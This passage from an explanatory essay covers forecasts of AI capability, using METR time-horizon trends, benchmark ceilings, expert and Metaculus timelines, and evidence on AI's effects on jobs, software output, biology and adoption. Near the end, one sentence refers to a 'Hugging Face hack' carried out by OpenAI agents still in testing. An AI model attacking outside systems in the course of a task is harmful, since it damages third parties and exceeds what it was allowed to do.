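The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, and one can write it as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

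where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and if *k* is smaller the gap is wider.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model can do half of the tasks like METR's that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work for 12 hours, or that it can do half of all tasks that take a person that long. In the original study of twelve models, horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and doubled about every seven months.

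The choice of tasks affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and dropped some others. Although the models themselves had not changed, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

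Critics have attacked the scale itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to measuring a task's difficulty for a machine by how long it takes a person. At the time, a model that could write a long program might still miscount the letters in a word. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR for using a small, biased sample of people and unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or competing against other agents, and mistakes have consequences in few of them. METR acknowledged in its original paper that its tasks differ from real work in these ways. The measure has some support, because human time does predict where models fail within METR's own set of tasks. Later evidence bears on whether it also applies to other kinds of work.

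### An example: a month's work

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, would require log<sub>2</sub>(167/12), or 3.8, more doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that would take 338 days, until January 2027. It would take until February 2028 at the 196-day doubling time from METR's whole series since 2019.

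Requiring a higher success rate makes all of these dates later. In February, METR estimated the same model's 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, which is 7.3 doublings short of a month.

| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months (a common estimate in 2026) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days (METR's full series) | February 2028 | January 2030 |

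The choice between these two standards moves the date by ten months to almost two years. An employer or attacker who can easily check the results and retry may accept a 50% success rate, but even 80% is poor for work where mistakes have serious consequences. The date also depends on the starting model. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Starting from that model, with a four-month doubling time, moves the 80% date from July 2028 to about January 2028.

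METR updated its measure on 20 November 2026, which gives a partial check on the example. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

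If this refers to the 50% horizon, it doubled about every four months between February, when it was 12 hours, and September, when OpenAI released Astra and it reached 40 hours. Two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring the horizon to a month's work in April 2027, close to the middle row of the table. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks.

A forecast of slower growth has not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. A doubling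 time of 3.6 months still amounts to almost exactly tenfold growth a year.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to set an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

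This uncertainty affects the example. If the horizon doubles every four months, a true horizon of 5 hours would mean that AI reaches a month's work in October 2027, while 66 hours would have meant July 2026. So the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical accident. Harder tasks help reduce the uncertainty, but they are expensive to build, and few people will spend weeks on a test so that METR can time them. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

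The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, hit a similar ceiling with its cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% cyber horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. Both models completed the longest tasks almost every time, even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable horizon.

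AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, which are harder for models to solve completely. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and a previously unsolved attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. These results can show that a model has passed a particular milestone, but there are too few networks to measure how quickly ability is growing.

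Scores on other benchmarks are near the maximum too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra got the second score with a setup that let it keep its own reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which removes that reasoning so that companies' models compete on equal terms. A forecast of "80% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on the setup.

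### Whether the trend carries over to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how well AI agents perform on tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Estimated success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. This is a much lower level of performance than in METR's tests, which rated the best models as able to complete tasks that would take a person a week.

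The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sharpens the contrast by using an 80% standard. He estimates a real-work horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer. METR had expected some gap because it times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows a project may finish in as little as a tenth of the time. Naam argues that the gap is several times larger than that and growing.

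It is less clear that progress on real work is slow. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both findings can be right because the agents' success varies by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers give them both kinds of work, the weak areas will keep the 80% horizon short even as the agents improve elsewhere.

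METR's November update tested work that calls for judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The two results on evaluation design are a little hard to reconcile, though a design can be competent without being one that METR would want. Automatic checking makes it easier to train models on code and mathematics than on choosing a research direction, so one would expect a gap between work that can be checked this way and work that calls for judgement. Nobody has enough data yet to say how fast that gap is closing.

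### Dates from surveys, platforms and models

People predicted dates for human-level AI long before they had trends to extrapolate. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the failed predictions looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, but Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledged. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years is still a reason to distrust a date based only on intuition.

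In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In spring 2026, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

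On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, two questions about when general AI will arrive get most of the attention. For the "weakly general" question, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test (which checks whether it can seem human in conversation), do well on a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. For the "general" question, it must also pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car.

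The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses an explicit model of AI progress. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long AI's 80% horizon (the length of tasks it can complete with 80% reliability) takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

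Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the horizon is a weak basis for forecasting. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain makes them 2 times as fast, and doubling it again makes them 3 times as fast.

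In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a much earlier forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. By November every member of the group thought it would probably arrive during 2027.

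| Forecast | What has to happen | Conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
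| Metaculus "weakly general", July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus "general", July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including a physical one | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | During 2027 |

### The forecasting record

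Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been much too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores for the following summer. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they predicted 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI achieved one in July 2025.

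Specialists who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. One group measured how well models do when they must answer without written reasoning, and predicted that the time horizon for such tasks would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy to give a precise estimate. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR reviewed their own predictions for 2026, made on 14 January. About a month after they were made, the ones on software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

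The best-known forecast that ran ahead of events is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI's progress step by step up to a takeoff in 2027, when automated coding leads to superintelligence. By August 2025, commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) had noticed that actual progress was behind the scenario. The scenario's forecast for the top score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, was 85% by the end of that month, but the actual top score was about 75%. One version of its trend put the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes. One commenter could not see how any model that year would do eight times better.

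That commenter was right about the year. But Mythos Preview reached a four-hour horizon only a few months after the year ended, so the scenario was off by months on this point, not years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. At that pace, the progress that the scenario expects in twelve months takes sixteen. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo both helped write the scenario they graded, and their result depends on the averaging method. The February figure was already 75% when they averaged individual predictions rather than categories.

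In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by about as much as *AI 2027* had expected for five months later. So progress appears to be behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead of it on research speed. The comparison on research speed is much less certain, because it rests on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

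Metaculus forecasts of general AI have been wrong in both directions. In 2020, users expected it in about fifty years. By the end of 2024, their median was 2031, according to a review by Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By July 2026, the median had moved more than a year later, to October 2032, during a period of rapid progress. The forecast date for weakly general AI has also slipped, from around 2026 in the spring of 2023 to August 2028. Passing every test on a fixed list takes longer than excelling at most of them, and some of the delay may arise because somebody has to run the tests on a single system.

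The record only partly supports the conclusion that people underestimate progress on narrow tests and expect broad milestones too soon. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on benchmarks too, and most of the broad forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. This is a reason to give the 2050 date less weight, but it doesn't show that 2027 is right.

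### What definitions explain

Much of the spread in dates comes from differing definitions. AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents about the same future in two ways. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify logically and seems to come from the wording of the questions.

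OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". After the release of Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that future observers may regard it as the arrival of AGI, but the launch materials made no such claim. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, said that Astra's score on it is not proof of AGI. People who agree about Astra's test results can still disagree about whether it meets the charter's definition, because they differ over what counts as "most" work and how much supervision is compatible with autonomy.

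But forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures forecasters put it above 50%. FRI's experts and superforecasters gave median answers to the same question that were three years apart. In 2026, Kokotajlo moved his dates by a year or more without changing his definitions.

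Differences in definition also don't fully explain the gap between the AI Futures forecast and FRI's. An AI researcher better than any human team wouldn't necessarily outperform top professionals in every office job. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2050, but only if they believed that such AI researchers would need more than twenty years to automate the rest of office work. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen quickly. Most people who give late dates probably also doubt that such AI researchers will arrive so soon. They expect progress on tasks that a computer can check to carry over slowly to tasks that need judgement, and the tests that could settle this have only just begun.

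## Forecasting the effects on society

Someone can correctly forecast what AI systems will be able to do and still be wrong about the consequences. A new ability changes little until people adopt it. Even then, it may not affect anything important, such as employment or economic output. When it does, people respond, sometimes in ways that cancel the effect.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

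In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

He was roughly right about capability, at least for narrow tasks. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

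Hospitals were slower to adopt AI in radiology. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), the writer Deena Mousa counted over 700 AI programs for radiology that the US regulator had cleared. Most are limited to one question about one kind of scan, so a hospital would need dozens to cover the reading one radiologist does. The programs also tend to do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data.

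The effect on radiologists' work was even smaller. Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time reading images, so a program that halved their reading time would save 18% of their hours. That estimate assumes radiologists use the program well. In an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists who saw an AI program's assessments were no more accurate on average, although the program alone was more accurate than most of them.

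People's response then worked against Hinton's prediction, because doctors can order more scans when each one is faster and cheaper to read. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places, and average pay was about 48% higher than in 2015. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have an even greater shortage.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A Swedish trial with over 100,000 women partly supports him. AI cut doctors' work in reading mammograms by 44%, and the doctors found more cancers. But two doctors normally read each mammogram in Sweden, so AI could often replace one of the readings.

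### Multiplying the links

A forecaster can combine the four links by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each probability assumes the earlier links hold:

$$P = P(C) \times P(A \mid C) \times P(E \mid C, A) \times P(R \mid C, A, E)$$

A prediction about AI's effect on society can be improbable even when every step in it is likely. The capability has to arrive, people have to adopt it, adoption has to have the predicted effect, and the effect has to survive people's response. If each step is 70% likely to happen if the earlier ones happen, the probability of all four is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%.

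Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears one obstacle is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance of clearing the next should go up. Multiplying without this adjustment is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy".

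Many routes can also lead to the same outcome. Suppose there are five routes to a catastrophe, each with a 24% chance of causing it. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.76<sup>5</sup>, or 75%. In practice they will share some links. If all five need the same capability, which has a 70% chance of arriving, each route has a 34% chance once it arrives. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total is 0.7 × (1 − 0.657<sup>5</sup>), or 61%, which is still far above 24%. So multiplying the probabilities of the links is a good objection to a specific prediction, such as the end of radiology, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI will cause serious harm in some way.

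### Jobs

Economists have more data on jobs than on most other effects of AI. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, according to Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads probably isn't all due to AI* (2025).

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for early signs of AI's effect on employment in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown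 at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

Some of the evidence does point to AI. Young people lost ground in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but there was no similar pattern where users mostly work on tasks together with it. However, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other differences between occupations:

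| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, degrees and working from home | 8.0 points |

The last two figures are not clearly different from zero by the usual statistical standard. The adjustment for degrees is hard to interpret because AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as a measurement of what AI caused.

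Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment instead and found no jump. They used a monthly US government survey of households to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of the previous four summers. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads, at least not yet* (2026) gives the graduates' unemployment rates as 6.3% in 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026. When Fairlie and Wu added people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, the rate rose by nearly two points, but 2026 still did not stand out. The year's graduates did not face their highest unemployment in years, as Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried they could.

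The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and goes into sales instead is missing from the programming figures but is not unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations partly offset the losses in exposed ones, so their total employment fell only 1.9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the household survey is too imprecise to track young workers in exposed occupations.

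Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. New workers need supervision, which is harder to give from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. When analysed separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often too small to detect.

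The timing fits their explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the gap kept widening until mid-2026 and why it follows the use of AI for automation. The payroll estimate also falls by less than three points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of working from home. Deming suggests that remote work made junior jobs easier for AI to do by splitting them into self-contained tasks, which would make both explanations partly right. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the reduction could be anywhere from very small to about a fifth. None of this yet resembles the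 loss of half of entry-level jobs that Amodei predicted, though his prediction extends to 2030.

AI can affect society quickly when few steps separate its release from the effect. For example, a client on a freelance website can replace a writer with a chatbot the same day. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one such site, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

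### Output

AI tools have increased the amount of code that programmers write far more than the amount of software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and measured how their coding activity changed when they adopted three generations of AI tools. The cumulative increase was 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers also had agents that work with them interactively, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the 180% increase in activity produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

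Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort makes up poorly for a lack of human effort. A standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, is

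$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Y* is output, *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the work that only people do. All three start at 1. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, while *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of *A* would raise output by only 26%. But if AI learned to do the human part as well, and both rose to 2.8, output would rise by the full 180%. A bottleneck that keeps the effects small today could therefore make them arrive suddenly later, and a forecaster who extended the 30% trend would miss this.

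Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US. They estimated that this raised programmers' output by only 3.6%.

### Biology

Many people fear that AI will help novices make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with part of this work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet only on tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material.

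Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the other group did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

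Written tests would have suggested a larger benefit. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing laboratory problems. The trial shows that a high score on such questions doesn't guarantee that a model will help people succeed in the laboratory, but so few participants finished the sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

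In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance per year of one that kills over 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on laboratory questions, but fell to 0.4% if AI developers and companies that sell synthetic DNA also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but o3 appeared to have reached it before the study came out.

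### Will slow adoption slow the effects?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, products need long testing and organisations are right to be careful. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took decades.

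Narayanan and Kapoor warn against measuring AI adoption by how many people have tried a chatbot. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, people will have time to notice harms and build safety tools as they go.

Some historical evidence supports this. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the periods after computers and the internet arrived. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations changed at about the same pace each time.

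One reply is that AI agents may not require much reorganisation. Factories had to change for the electric motor, but an agent that can read email and use ordinary software could fit into an existing office. Another is that AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works. If it speeds up their research, capabilities will grow faster even if no hospital or bank has adopted it.

Figures from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on the wider economy. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Census Bureau broadened its question in between, so some of the increase since 2023 comes from the new wording. If the share keeps growing by half a percentage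 point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If adoption instead follows an S-curve, speeding up before it levels off, the share will reach 50% in late 2029.

McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their profits stayed at 37%.

Adoption looks much faster inside AI laboratories. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure deserves some suspicion because Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. But it would have to be too high by a very large factor for the increase to match the four-point rise among US firms. It remains unclear how much human bottlenecks, like those in software, limit the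 resulting gain in research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is much stronger for jobs than for accidents and attacks. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to change how they work, so it will probably come slowly if it comes at all. The Hugging Face hack required no adoption outside OpenAI, because the agents were still being tested. Attackers can also use AI without going through the kind of approval process a hospital requires.

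Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it mostly disagree about how technology has changed history and how far ahead anyone can predict. Knowing how the models work does not settle this dispute. They want to broaden who counts as an expert. Hinton, whom they cite, has attributed the difference between AI optimists and pessimists to temperament.

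### Forecasts that change what they predict

People act on forecasts about society, so a prediction that the world will need fewer radiologists can help cause a shortage of them. In a survey of 484 UK medical students published in 2020, 49% said that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology.

Other forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. Managers who expect AI to replace junior staff may stop hiring before the software can do the work. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, claims that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, forecasts about AI may have caused some of the early fall in junior hiring. Fisher and Severini describe a similar effect among AI developers, who have a strong reason to race to build AI first if they believe it will transform society.

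A public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose a harm has a 60% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, but publishing a forecast *f* leads people to take precautions that change the chance to 0.6 − 0.5*f*. A forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would lower it to 40% and so be correct.

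This works only if people react gradually. If a government bans a technology whenever the forecast risk reaches 50%, and the ban cuts the risk from 60% to 10%, no public forecast can be correct. The risk stays at 60% if the forecast is below 50%, and falls to 10% if the forecast is 50% or more. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a separate probability for each response, as the biosecurity experts did when they estimated the risk with and without safeguards.

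### What scenarios add

A point forecast gives a date or a probability for one event. A scenario describes a sequence of events, including what people do about them, so it can reveal forecasts that don't fit together. Someone might predict that half of entry-level office jobs will vanish by 2030 and also that governments will barely regulate AI before then. A scenario for those years would have to explain why voters tolerated both the job losses and the lack of regulation.

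Scenarios can also help people prepare for events that they consider unlikely. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell imagined a sudden restriction of oil supply, and by the company's account this helped its managers react when one happened in 1973.

*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a way to generate scenarios at random. Kokotajlo listed developments that might happen before advanced general AI, such as much stronger persuasion tools or a global catastrophe. He and a colleague then made a button that picks a combination of them according to probabilities the user chooses. He once concluded that his own probabilities were too high because the futures they produced were too crazy. The button ignores correlations between the developments, so he suggests generating five years at a time and revising the probabilities before the next five.

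Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the US and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave a higher probability, although the first event can't be more likely, since it is one case of the second. But detail also makes a scenario easier to check afterwards, and it allowed people to grade *AI 2027* item by item.

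### Which consequences people have forecast well

Forecasts of where people would use AI have been fairly accurate. In 2023, when few people had used a language model at work, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated how exposed each occupation's tasks were to the technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found closely similar patterns in young people's employment whether they sorted occupations by these ratings or by how often people asked Claude for help with the occupations' tasks.

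People have been much worse at predicting the size and timing of effects. Before the elections of 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation, which it linked to AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute later found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the UK, French and European elections, and no clear sign that any of it had changed a result.

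Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) shows the contrast between technical and social forecasts. He correctly expected very expensive training runs and US limits on AI chip exports. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide much of the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on anything like that scale.

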